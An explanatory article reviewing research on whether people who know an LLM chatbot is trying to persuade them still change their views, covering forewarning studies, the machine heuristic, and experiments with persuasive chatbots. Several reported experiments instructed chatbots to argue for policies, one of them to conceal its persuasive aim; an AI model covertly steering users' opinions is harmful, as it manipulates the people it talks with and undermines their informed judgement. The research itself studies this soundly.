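# The explanation-machine effect: why people who know a machine is persuading them may still change their minds

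## What the effect claims, and what would count as evidence for it

People usually resist a message more once they see that someone means to persuade them. The explanation-machine effect is the hypothesis that this defence works less well against a machine, because people hear a machine's reasons as neutral explanation but a person's as advocacy. The machines are large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text to write answers and arguments and that power chatbots such as ChatGPT. The hypothesis borrows from older work in social psychology and consumer research. Most of the relevant evidence comes from recent experiments in which people read messages by an LLM or chat with one, often about politics. No published study appears to use the phrase "explanation machine" in this sense, and the effect is not an established laboratory finding.

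### People who knew, and moved anyway

A British experiment shows the behaviour the hypothesis tries to explain. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 adults chat with an LLM that argued for one of 60 policies, such as a flat tax rate (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). Before the chat, 497 of them had to spend at least ten seconds on a card that read "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The card also showed the policy and the chatbot's instructions, which included an order to keep quiet about its aim. A banner around the chat window repeated the warning.

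The participants then exchanged between two and six rounds of messages with the chatbot. On average, those who had read the warning moved 6.3 points toward the policy on a 0–100 scale, compared with 12.6 points for those who saw no notice and 13.1 for those who saw only a label identifying their partner as an AI. Knowing the chatbot's aim roughly halved the movement.

### How people defend themselves against human persuaders

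Research on human persuaders gives some reason to find this odd. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics and use that knowledge to cope with attempts to influence them. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes this knowledge as consumers' literacy in common marketing tactics, together with their assumptions about what marketers hope to gain. A shopper who recognises "only two left" as a sales tactic stops treating it as information about the stock. The model grew out of the study of buyers and sellers. Most adults have had decades to learn what salespeople are after, but only a few years to form a view of what a chatbot's operator might be after.

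Psychologists test the defence directly by forewarning people that a message is meant to persuade them, or by telling them which way it will argue. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, pooled 17 studies that compared warned and unwarned listeners who received the same message. Warned listeners agreed with the message less, with *d* = −0.38 (95% confidence interval −0.48 to −0.28), where *d* is the difference between the groups' average attitudes divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's two experiments of 1977, which Wood and Quinn analysed separately, gave effects about twice as large, −0.74 and −0.75. In those experiments, warned participants had several minutes before the message, during which they wrote down their thoughts.

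Forewarned listeners often use those minutes for counterarguing, which means producing reasons against a message, silently or aloud. In three of the experiments in Wood and Quinn's collection, researchers distracted some groups with an unrelated task between the warning and the message. The warnings produced strong resistance in the undistracted groups, with effects of −1.50, −1.57 and −0.69, but the corresponding effects in the distracted groups were 0.56, 0.12 and 0.06, none clearly different from zero. The groups were small, some with only 20 people, but the pattern suggests that a warning protects people largely by giving them a chance to argue back.

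Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of reactance offers a different account. Reactance is the urge to resist when people feel pressure on their freedom to decide. According to the theory, a listener who learns of a persuasive aim rejects the message to reassert that freedom, without needing to think about the topic. Wood and Quinn found mixed support. In 20 studies that measured attitudes after the warning but before any message, people had moved *towards* the coming message (*d* = 0.37), and they moved further when the warning mentioned an intent to persuade, which is the opposite of what reactance predicts. Wood and Quinn's explanation is that people give way in advance because they don't want to look gullible. The shift was large when people expected to hear from an expert (0.71) and absent when they expected a peer (−0.04). Timing therefore matters in research on chatbots, since a warning can have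 opposite effects before and after the conversation.

Another result from the same review makes the British experiment less surprising. Seven studies compared people who received both a warning and a message with people who received neither. The first group still agreed with the message more, at *d* = 0.21. This estimate is uncertain, because when Wood and Quinn allowed for real differences between studies, the interval ran from −0.15 to 0.61, which includes zero. Still, it suggests that human persuaders also keep some influence over people who know they are being persuaded.

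Six studies of warnings varied whether the topic had immediate consequences for the participants, and in five of them the warning produced more resistance when it did. In one, the warning's effect was −1.32 for people with something at stake and −0.17 for people without. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants rated the importance of their assigned policies at only 42 to 44 out of 100 on average. Some of the opinion change that occurred despite the warning may therefore reflect weak interest in the topic and have little to do with machines.

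### Argument, explanation and manipulation

The hypothesis depends on the difference between an argument, which gives reasons to accept a claim still in dispute, and an explanation, which gives reasons why something is so. Hahn and Tešić (2023), in *Argument and Explanation*, illustrate the difference with a piece of cheese that someone finds nibbled in the kitchen. A mouse explains the nibbled cheese, but nobody needs a mouse as an argument that the cheese has been nibbled, because they can see that it has. The nibbled cheese is, however, an argument that there is a mouse.

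An explanation usually starts from something both sides already accept. A listener who takes an argument as an explanation may therefore grant the conclusion before examining the reasons, which is why the confusion could matter for persuasion. The two are easy to confuse because, as Hahn and Tešić point out, both answer a "why" question, and some statements are both. For example, "Revenue rose after the reform because fewer people hid their income" explains a rise in revenue, but in a conversation about whether to adopt a flat tax, it is also a reason to adopt one.

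The chatbot in the British experiment blurred the line between persuasion and explanation by advocating in the manner of a patient teacher. It was instructed to act as a canvasser, break complex information into digestible pieces, correct misconceptions with facts and build a logical case without emotional appeals. This is a problem for the hypothesis, because a human canvasser who wrote the same way might also sound like someone explaining. If participants took the chatbot's messages as explanation, the writing style could be the cause, regardless of who they thought had written them.

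Persuasion also differs from manipulation. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) says that persuasion changes minds by giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation bypasses that process by deceiving them. The explanation-machine effect is primarily a claim about persuasion, because the listener can read the machine's reasons and dispute them. But the distinction can blur when the machine's purpose is hidden, since a listener who sees every reason may still misjudge why it is being offered. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr attribute what is objectionable about covert influence to this concealment of purpose, and their own chatbot was instructed to conceal its purpose.

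### The hypothesis as a chain

The proposal consists of five steps, and each depends on the one before it:

1. The listener recognises that the speaker is a machine.
2. The listener infers that a machine has no stake in the matter.
3. The listener therefore hears its reasons as explanation.
4. Because explanations do not call for a rebuttal, the listener argues back less.
5. With fewer objections in the way, the reasons shift the listener's attitude.

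The second step relies on what psychologists call the machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are objective, accurate and free of motives. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes a finding by the researchers Tormala and Lu that helps make the chain plausible. People were more receptive to messages against their own position when the researchers attributed them to an AI. Participants considered an AI less biased than a person, less intent on persuading them and better informed. But people defer to experts even when they know them to be partisan, so if the AI's advantage came from its apparent expertise, the finding would not support the second or third step.

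The later steps can also happen for other reasons. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, reports that people argued less with a partner they believed to be an AI, and changed their views more as a result. He attributes this to their belief that an AI could not change its mind, which made arguing with it seem pointless. This explanation does not require people to see the AI as neutral, since they might believe the same of a fanatic. Reduced counterarguing is therefore necessary for the hypothesis but not enough to confirm it. A researcher must also show that perceived neutrality caused the reduction.

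### A weak claim and a strong one

The effect can refer to either of two claims. The weak claim is that people who know a machine is trying to change their view still shift to some degree. The strong claim is that a machine persuades more than a person would, because it feels neutral. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* raises a version of the strong claim when it asks whether ChatGPT's persuasive potential comes from people's perception of it as especially knowledgeable or neutral.

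The British result is evidence only about the weak claim. It involved no human persuader, so it cannot show that a machine has an advantage over one, and Wood and Quinn's seven studies suggest that warned people may shift for human persuaders as well. Testing the strong claim requires comparing speakers who use the same words. Otherwise, a chatbot may outdo a human campaigner because it writes better arguments or has more facts to hand, which would be a content effect. The strong claim predicts a source effect, in which the same words persuade people more or less depending on who they believe is speaking. Even a clear source effect would not establish the strong claim until someone showed that it came from perceived neutrality, and not from apparent expertise or the futility of arguing with software.

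### What it means to "know"

"People who know they are being persuaded" can refer to people with different kinds of knowledge. A person may know that the speaker is a machine, that companies and campaigns in general can set such machines to persuade, or that this particular machine has instructions to win them over to a flat tax. Someone can easily know the general fact without applying it to the conversation on the screen, much as people who know that advertisers pay for product placement still watch a film without thinking about it.

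Researchers use notices that give people different parts of this knowledge. An identity label states that the speaker is an AI, but not what its aim is. An intent disclosure states that the AI has instructions to persuade, and towards what position. In the British experiment, the identity label gave participants almost no new information, since 98–99% of every group, including the group without a label, correctly said afterwards that they had talked with an AI chatbot. The intent disclosure was more specific. But even the participants who saw no notice had some indication of the purpose, because the researchers presented every conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. These participants moved 12.6 points after being given a fair clue that someone wanted their support, though they may not have picked up on it.

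### Measuring a shift

An attitude shift is the change in a person's rating of a claim or policy from before a message to after it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked participants three questions before and after the chat, each answered on a slider from 0 to 100. Participants rated how far they supported the policy, whether it would be a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reversed the "bad idea" scores and averaged the three. A person whose average goes from 45 to 55 has shifted by 10 points, and may have moved from mild opposition to mild support.

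Persuasion accounts for only part of such a change. People may also answer differently the second time because they have thought about the topic for a few minutes or guessed what the researchers hope to find. In studies that recruit only people with extreme views, some participants gave an unusually extreme first answer by chance, and their answers will move back towards the middle without any persuasion. Researchers can account for these changes with an untreated group, whose members answer the questions twice but receive no persuasive message on the topic. Subtracting this group's average change from that of the group that received the message gives the average change the message caused.

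Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had no untreated group. The chatbot argued for the policy with everyone, including participants in the "control" condition. Because participants were randomly assigned to the notices, the gap between the groups is sound evidence of what the intent disclosure did. It is less certain that the chatbot caused all of the 6.3-point shift that remained. If, for example, an untreated group would have drifted 2 points towards the policies, the chatbot would have moved people by 10.6 points without a notice and by 4.3 points with the intent disclosure. About 40% of its influence would then have survived the disclosure, rather than half.

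There is some reason to think the true drift was modest. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took their policies from an earlier British study of more than 42,000 people. Simon notes that this study measured change against a control group, and it found an average effect of about 10 points. They chose policies on which it had found comparatively large effects, between 10.1 and 21.3 points after some adjustment. Their before-and-after change of 12.6 points falls within that range, but they used a newer model and a different sample, so the comparison is not conclusive.

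Some studies ask people directly how much their views have changed. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, had 770 Italians talk with an LLM once a week for four weeks and rate how much each conversation had changed their views. The study had no untreated group for comparison. Self-reports can also miss the effect because, if the hypothesis is right, people who shift will often feel that they have learned something and may not report that anyone changed their mind.

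In a full test, researchers would give participants the same message, telling half that a person wrote it and half that a machine did. They would disclose the persuasive aim to some people in each half, and a separate control group would receive no message. The weak claim requires that people who know the machine's aim change their views more than the control group. The strong claim requires that they change their views more than people who know a human author has the same aim, and that perceived neutrality explains the difference. If the usual defence against persuasion is weaker against machines, disclosing the aim should also reduce the machine's influence less than the person's.

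Comparing published figures gives only weak evidence for the effect, because the experiments differ in more than whether the persuader was a machine. The intent disclosure in the British experiment reduced persuasion by *d* = 0.25, while the warnings about human persuaders that Wood and Quinn pooled reduced it by 0.38. The difference is in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but the older experiments date from 1961 to 1996 and used other topics and fixed messages instead of a conversation. The British participants had also already heard that a campaign was behind the chatbot, so the warning told them less that was new.

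## Do people believe that a machine has no stake in the argument?

The explanation-machine effect requires people to believe that a machine has no stake in what it argues for. This can mean that it has no motive (it wants nothing from the listener) or that it has no slant (its statements do not systematically favour one side). Either can exist without the other. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, for example, has a slant but no motive. Participants in Tormala and Lu's research saw an AI as less biased than a person, but in surveys most people say they do not trust AI to be unbiased.

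### The machine heuristic

S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher at Pennsylvania State University, developed the idea of the machine heuristic to explain how people judge automated systems they know little about. A cue such as the words "written by AI" reminds people of their general beliefs about machines, for example that they are precise or impartial. People then apply those beliefs to the message without checking whether the beliefs fit.

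Yang and Sundar (2024), in *Machine heuristic*, developed a questionnaire to measure how strongly a person relies on this shortcut. They drew up statements using an open-ended survey of 270 people, gave them to another 448 to see which answers were correlated, and checked the resulting pattern on a further 411. They ended up with a seven-item scale and six groups of words that describe machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. Only "fair" comes close to neutrality. A person may rely heavily on the heuristic because they consider machines expert and efficient, yet have no view about whether machines are fair. So even if a chatbot persuaded people with high scores more easily, that alone would not show that perceived neutrality was the reason.

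### An agent without goals of its own

In *Artificial Intelligence and Persuasion* (2020), the marketing researchers Tae Woo Kim and Adam Duhachek propose that people do not think artificial agents have goals or intentions of their own, and so pay attention to how such an agent acts and not to why. They base this on construal-level theory, which distinguishes between thinking about an action abstractly, in terms of its purpose, and concretely, in terms of its steps. If they are right, messages from a machine should work better when they are about how to do something. Several studies with 1,668 participants in total supported this prediction.

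Boston University's *Artificial intelligence and persuasion* (2020) describes an experiment in which participants browsed one of four websites that encouraged them to use sunscreen. The site featured either a human doctor or Watson, IBM's AI system, and its message explained either how to use sunscreen ("Apply sunscreen 30 minutes before going out") or why ("Using sunscreen means healthy skin"). Participants then said how likely they were to use sunscreen. When the site featured Watson, the "how" message persuaded people more than the "why" message. When it featured the doctor, the type of message made no difference.

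The result fits the idea that people see no motive behind a machine's words, but it also poses a problem for the explanation-machine effect. Political persuasion is largely about why people should support something, and "why" messages suited Watson poorly. A defender of the effect could answer that much of a chatbot's case for a policy is closer to "how", because it describes mechanisms, such as how a flat tax would change the income people declare. Instructions for applying sunscreen cannot settle the matter, because they are hardly arguments. Kim and Duhachek also found that the pattern depended on how much the agent could learn from its environment, since learning conflicts with most people's idea of a machine. Today's chatbots adapt to what users tell them, so people may no longer think of them as they thought of Watson.

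Related experiments on money test the belief about motives more directly. In one that Kim describes in UTS's *Hey Siri, how persuasive is AI?*, a person or an AI receives $100 and offers the participant $20. If the participant refuses, both get nothing. People often reject such an offer from a person because it seems unfair, but they were much more likely to accept it from an AI. Kim argues that this is because people do not suspect an algorithm of wanting to exploit them. Participants were less likely to accept when the AI had human-like features or a human name.

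The American Marketing Association's *Bad News?* (2022) also reports that consumers responded better to a disappointing offer when it came from an AI and to a generous one when it came from a person. This fits better with the idea that people see a machine as neither greedy nor generous than with a general good opinion of machines, which should have favored the AI with both kinds of offer.

But even if a machine has no stake in the argument, the person or company using it may have one. Kim himself warns that a mortgage company could get away with unfairly high interest rates by presenting them as an algorithm's calculation. In a survey for University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 41.5% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", a belief that gives them good reason to ask whose instructions a chatbot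 is following. Only 28.9% thought that such systems can operate in the public's best interest.

### The same message from an AI and from a person

The most direct evidence on whether people see a machine as more neutral than a person comes from *Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025), which reports four preregistered experiments with about 2,100 participants. Participants read a message that argued against their own position. The wording was the same for everyone, but some were led to believe that the message came from an AI and others that it came from a person.

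In two of the experiments, with 457 and 449 participants, the message was about universal healthcare and the AI was ChatGPT. The human author was a fellow participant in one experiment and an expert on the topic in the other. Participants rated how biased and informative the source was, and how much it intended to persuade them.

| Average rating | ChatGPT | Fellow participant | ChatGPT | Expert |
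|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 4.14 | 4.64 | 4.21 | 5.06 |
| Informativeness | 6.16 | 5.30 | 6.35 | 5.82 |
| Intent to persuade | 5.17 | 5.59 | 5.26 | 6.54 |

*The left pair of columns comes from the first experiment and the right pair from the second.*

ChatGPT did better on all three measures in both experiments, but participants still thought it had some intent to persuade. They rated that intent only 0.42 points below a fellow participant's. The gap with the expert was three times as large, mainly because participants thought the expert was trying harder to persuade them than a fellow participant was. ChatGPT's own rating hardly changed. Against a fellow participant, ChatGPT's biggest advantage was in informativeness, which concerns knowledge rather than neutrality. Participants even rated it as more informative than the expert.

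The other two experiments measured what people were willing to do with the message. In one, 529 people read a text about vaccination attributed to either Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, or a social media influencer. Those who thought Bard had written it felt more receptive to the opposing position and were more willing to share the message and look for more information. Each difference was unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < .001), but *p*-values don't show how large the differences were.

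In the last experiment, 665 people read a text about gun control attributed either to PaLM 2 (another Google model) or to an advocacy group. Those who saw the AI label were again more receptive and more willing to share. They also felt less hostile towards people on the other side. On a "feeling thermometer", where higher numbers mean warmer feelings, they gave the other side 40.5, compared with 36.0 among those who saw the advocacy group's label (*p* = .02). They also credited the other side with slightly more positive traits (4.81 compared with 4.45, *p* = .03).

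Lu and colleagues used mediation analysis on the vaccination experiment to estimate how much of the label's effect ran through each of several perceptions. They found that perceived bias, perceived intent to persuade and perceived informativeness all contributed to the effects on openness, sharing and information seeking. This supports the neutrality step, but also the rival explanation from apparent expertise. The analysis cannot establish the direction of cause and effect, because the researchers did not assign these perceptions at random. Someone who found the message reasonable may have concluded afterwards that the source was unbiased.

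Most of these outcomes measure openness rather than attitude change. A person can feel receptive to the case against vaccines, read more about it and still favour vaccines as strongly as before. Warmer feelings towards opponents are a change in attitude towards people, but not towards gun control. The paper's abstract mentions preliminary evidence that an AI source can "facilitate attitude change", but the results it describes for the four experiments do not include attitudes to the policies themselves.

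The choice of human sources also matters, because influencers and advocacy groups often have an obvious interest in winning people over. An AI can seem neutral next to them without seeming neutral in general. In Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion*, Tormala says that when people from the other side try to convince us, we tend to assume they are uninformed, biased and out to win. The AI's advantage may be mainly that it avoids this suspicion. A stricter test would compare it with a person who has no visible interest in the outcome, such as a reference librarian.

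### When a chatbot appears to take sides

Changing a source's label from AI to human changes several beliefs about the source at once, including how much it knows. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) isolated perceived neutrality better by using the same chatbot throughout and changing how partisan it appeared.

In December 2025 and January 2026, researchers had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic belief with ChatGPT. Each participant held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen, or that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to convince participants of the economists' view in three rounds of messages, using whatever arguments and tone would be most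 persuasive but without making up evidence. Participants rated their agreement with the mistaken belief from 0 to 4 before and after the chat, and those who switched to the economists' statement scored 0.

Before the chat, each participant saw one of four screens, chosen at random:

- **No information:** a blank waiting screen.
- **General warning:** a notice that AI systems may still be biased despite efforts to make them balanced, and that people should treat them as helpful tools and not as definitive sources.
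- **Light partisan cue:** a notice that ChatGPT's training data contained a lot of material from the other party's side of politics, so that its answers might "inadvertently reflect" that side's views.
- **Strong partisan cue:** the same notice, with true information about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Republicans read that he had donated to Democrats and once compared Donald Trump to Hitler, and saw a photo of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and saw a photo of him with Trump.

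Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points among people who saw the blank screen, by 0.93 with the light cue and by 0.86 with the strong cue. The light cue reduced persuasion by 23% (95% confidence interval 9–35%) and the strong cue by 28% (16–40%). DiGiuseppe and Robison also counted complete reversals, in which people who had at least moderately agreed with the mistaken belief ended up not agreeing with it at all or agreeing with the economists' statement instead. With the blank screen, 34.4% of participants reversed completely, compared with 22.1% with the strong cue.

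The researchers assigned the cues at random, so this is good evidence that a chatbot persuades people less when they think it is biased against their side. It is stronger evidence than a mediation analysis can provide. It is also stronger than the evidence from an earlier study by Goel and colleagues, which, as DiGiuseppe and Robison point out, measured people's beliefs about AI neutrality without changing them. Participants who saw the strong cue also wrote more and argued more with the chatbot, which fits the later steps of the hypothesis.

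However, 72% of the shift remained even with the strong cue. If chatbots persuade mainly because they seem neutral, questioning ChatGPT's neutrality should have reduced the shift more. But some participants may have ignored or disbelieved the cue. Between 76% and 80% of participants could correctly say afterwards which bias, if any, the researchers had mentioned, but people who remember a claim may still doubt it. Losing faith in the chatbot's neutrality could therefore reduce the shift by more than 28%.

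Like the British experiment, this one had no untreated group, so drift may account for part of the shift. If drift accounted for 0.2 points in every group, the strong cue would have removed 34% of the actual persuasion.

The partisan cues made ChatGPT seem less neutral and also linked it to the party that participants opposed, so some of the lost persuasion may reflect hostility to that party. The general warning, which did not name a side, produced almost the same result as the blank screen (a difference of 0.03 points, with a standard error of 0.09). People may not mind a vague possibility of bias, or the warning may have resembled the usual small print under a chat window and changed nobody's opinion of ChatGPT.

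The experiment is also more informative about slant than about motive. The light cue described the bias as an accident of the training data, yet it still reduced persuasion by almost a quarter. The information about Altman hinted at a motive but added only five percentage points, well within the margin of error. Like the British experiment, this one had no human persuader, so it cannot test the strong claim.

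### People who already see a slant

Many people see political bias in chatbots even without a partisan cue. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models* (2025), the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had 10,007 Americans compare answers from 24 LLMs to questions on 30 political topics. The respondents, including many Democrats, perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning. They saw one widely used model as left-leaning on 24 of the 30 topics.

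People saw four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which they rated on average as close to neutral, according to *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025). They rated models from xAI, Elon Musk's company, as having the second-strongest left-leaning slant, although xAI advertises its commitment to unbiased answers. People also perceived a left-leaning slant in an Alibaba model's answer that called for abolishing the death penalty on the grounds that human life is always valuable. The answer did not mention victims' families or whether the penalty deters crime.

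These findings weaken the neutrality step for questions of value. But the researchers asked people to judge slant, and people who notice it when asked may not think about it in an ordinary conversation. Most people who saw the blank screen in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's political bias, though Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it was biased against their party. Most experts also agree on the answers to that experiment's economic questions, whereas Westwood, Grimmer and Hall deliberately chose topics that facts alone cannot resolve. People may be more likely to see a chatbot as neutral when it explains trade deficits than when it explains the death penalty.

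When the researchers instructed the models to take a neutral stance, people perceived the answers as less slanted, and Republicans became somewhat more interested in using the models. How neutral an answer seems therefore depends partly on its wording, as well as on beliefs about who wrote it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants compared ChatGPT's advice on 50 personal dilemmas with the replies of newspaper columnists. They rated ChatGPT's advice as more balanced, more complete and more helpful, but still preferred to take their own problems to a human.

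### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

That preference is an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to favour human judgement over an algorithm's, even when the algorithm performs better. The psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed in 2015 that people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Other researchers have found the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation. In a word-association experiment that Bertina and Shakeri mention, people relied on an algorithm's suggestions more than they should have.

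Much of the research on aversion to machines is about letting them make decisions. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of American adults have used a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, but that they are far less comfortable with AI making decisions about them. A person who reads a chatbot's argument still makes the decision, so someone can dislike having machines decide and still listen to a machine's reasons.

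But people can also be averse to messages from AI. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a study by Karinshak and colleagues in which people who did not know the source rated AI-written pro-vaccination messages above those of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. When they knew the source, they preferred the CDC's messages and trusted the AI's less. In Lu and colleagues' experiment on the same topic, Bard had the advantage over an influencer, which suggests that an AI's standing depends heavily on the human source it is compared with. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* considers the machine heuristic as a reason an AI label might help to correct false beliefs, but concludes that chatbots succeed "despite being perceived as AI".

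### Whether trust in AI's neutrality is changing

The best available comparison over time shows little change in Americans' trust in AI to make unbiased decisions. In March 2025, 35% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount, and 55% trusted it not much or not at all, according to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A little over a year later, YouGov's *AI* (2026) reported 32% and 56%. The earlier poll had a margin of error of four percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance.

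Other polls also find more scepticism than trust, though their questions differ too much to establish a trend. In Verasight's *Americans are split on whether generative AI is neutral* (2025), 39% of respondents said generative AI is not a neutral tool, 35% said it is and 26% were unsure. The Center Square's *Poll* reports that 57% of voters in a June 2026 poll of 2,585 people had little or no trust in AI to provide accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events.

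People think more highly of AI's knowledge. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* (2026) reports that in July 2026, 44% of Americans said AI is better than humans at answering questions that require factual knowledge, while 18% said it is worse. This fits the explanation that AI persuades people because it seems expert.

The polls do not necessarily contradict the experiments. Pollsters usually ask about AI on its own, while Lu and colleagues compared ratings of an AI with ratings of a human opponent. Someone can distrust an AI's neutrality and still consider it less biased than an advocacy group. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* similarly reports that people viewed AI more favourably if they had first thought about the limitations of human decisions. The hypothesis needs only this relative advantage, provided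 it is large enough for people to hear the machine's reasons as explanation.

The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026 (Gallup, 2026), but someone may fear for their job and still think a chatbot gives impartial answers. DiGiuseppe and Robison expect politicians' attacks on chatbots to threaten their perceived neutrality, citing President Trump's order against "woke AI" and Democratic complaints about racial and gender bias. So far, the parties differ little, with 37% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats trusting AI to make unbiased decisions in YouGov's 2026 poll. Opinions of the companies behind the chatbots have diverged more. Republicans and Democrats viewed AI companies about equally favourably in 2024, but The Washington Times (2026) reports that two years later Democrats had almost no favourable view of them.

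## Why people argue back less with a machine

The fourth step of the explanation-machine effect is that people argue back less with a machine. Tomaino and S. Jung ran experiments that support this, but they attribute the reduction to a belief that a machine's position is fixed rather than to its apparent neutrality.

### How arguing protects a belief

Arguing back can protect a belief in two ways. People may find weaknesses in the other side's reasons and so give those reasons less weight. They may also strengthen their own belief, because each reply makes them recall and rehearse a reason for it. Tomaino and Jung's explanation relies on this second effect.

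Tomaino gives the example of two people who disagree about when to exercise. One prefers the morning because a workout gives them energy for the day. The other answers that evening exercise can relieve stress, improve sleep and fit better around work. The first person replies that it is easier to get motivated in the morning. This reply gives them a second reason for preferring the morning, even though it doesn't refute the points about stress, sleep and work. If the other person keeps arguing, they will have to think of a third. So if self-rehearsal protects beliefs, a person can argue badly and still come away as convinced as before.

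Petty and Cacioppo's experiments on forewarning also fit the self-rehearsal explanation. Warned participants could guess what the speaker would say but could not yet answer it, so they probably spent much of the wait before the message going over their own views.

### One chatbot under two descriptions

Tomaino and Jung's participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as the best time of day to exercise. The researchers told some that they were talking with an AI chatbot and others that they were talking with another participant. In both cases an LLM wrote the replies, with instructions to persuade participants of the opposite of their initial view.

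The researchers measured how much participants argued back by analysing what they typed. People who thought they were talking with an AI expressed less explicit disagreement, used fewer negations and contrasting words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. The count of reasons comes closest to measuring self-rehearsal. The word "but" is a rougher sign of arguing, since people also use it when they concede ("I liked mornings, but you have a point").

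Counting words in a transcript does not rely on people's memory of the conversation, but it misses objections they kept to themselves. Someone who thinks arguing with software is pointless may type "OK" and still disagree. But if participants had merely hidden their objections, the AI should not have persuaded them more than the supposed person did.

Tomaino's summary of the experiments gives the direction of these differences but not their size. The same author wrote the replies in every condition, but their content was not held constant. A participant who raised three objections will have read answers to them, while one who raised none may have read a more orderly case for the other side. Part of the AI's advantage may therefore come from differences in what people read.

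### Why people see no point in arguing

In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than people. Tomaino reports that many, when asked why, said an AI cannot genuinely hold an opinion or that its position is effectively hard-coded. He and Jung propose that people enjoy changing another person's mind and expect little of that satisfaction from an AI.

Telling participants that the AI could be persuaded made them argue more and reduced its advantage. This is the best evidence for the researchers' explanation that people argue less with a machine because they believe it can't be persuaded. The message changed that belief while participants still thought they were talking with a machine. If people had held back only because the AI seemed neutral, learning that it could be persuaded should have made little difference. But the message may also have changed other beliefs, since an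 AI that gives way to its users may seem less expert.

Giving participants the goal of persuading their partner had the same effect. This shows that people can argue with an AI but usually lack the motivation, though it does not show why. One possibility is that they hear the AI's reasons as neutral explanation, and so have no motive to argue until a researcher supplies one.

The AI also lost its advantage when participants received a one-way message, which suggests that the advantage depends on having a chance to reply. The explanation-machine effect would not predict this loss. People can object silently to a message they cannot answer, and if a machine's reasons sound like explanation, people should raise fewer silent objections as well. The machine should then keep at least some of its advantage.

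Lu and colleagues also used one-way messages, but their participants were more receptive when they thought an AI had written the messages. The two results may be compatible, because Lu and colleagues mostly measured openness rather than agreement.

### A fixed position or a neutral one

People who think a machine's position is fixed may know that it is arguing against them. They stop arguing back because they don't expect to change its position, but they still hear its reasons as advocacy.

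The answers from the pilot studies do not cleanly separate this belief from perceived neutrality. Calling a position "hard-coded" suggests that somebody chose it, which is nearly the opposite of neutrality. But people who said that an AI cannot hold an opinion may have considered it both fixed and neutral, because an AI without opinions has no stake in the argument.

Perceived neutrality also appears to affect how much people argue. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants argued more with ChatGPT after the researchers strongly linked it to the other party. A chatbot with a built-in bias should seem at least as hard to persuade as any other, so a belief that arguing is futile cannot easily explain the increase.

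The two explanations also predict different effects of disclosure. If people hold back because a machine seems neutral, telling them that it has instructions to persuade should make them argue back more. If they hold back because its position seems fixed, the same notice might discourage them further, since a machine under instructions is unlikely to change its position. People do argue back more when told of the persuasive intent, which fits the neutrality explanation better.

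Researchers could separate the explanations by describing the same chatbot in four ways. They would tell participants that it either has no side or was built to serve one, and that it either changes its position when users give good reasons or never does.

| Description of the chatbot | Arguing if a fixed position is what discourages it | Arguing if neutrality is what discourages it |
|---|---|---|
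| No side, changes its position | More | Less |
| No side, never changes its position | Less | Less |
| Serves one side, changes its position | More | More |
| Serves one side, never changes its position | Less | More |

The predictions differ in the first and last rows, so those rows are decisive. The researchers would need to check that each description changed only the intended belief, since a chatbot described as listening to objections may also seem fairer. They could add a human partner described as never changing their mind. If Tomaino and Jung are right, people should argue as little with that person as with a machine.

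### People who argue anyway

Some people openly resist chatbots. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) describe their analysis of transcripts from DebunkBot, a chatbot that earlier researchers had instructed to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Using statistical modelling and a close reading of the conversations, they found that resistance played a central role among the participants most invested in a conspiracy theory.

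Some of these people attacked the chatbot rather than its evidence. One said that it "can't distinguish nuance" and accepted anything people told it as true. Others argued that liberals program all AI chatbots. Wardle and colleagues call the first kind of complaint negative anthropomorphism: attributing human failings such as gullibility to a machine and dismissing its arguments for that reason. Someone who thinks a chatbot naively repeats official sources may believe it has no motive and still see no reason to trust it.

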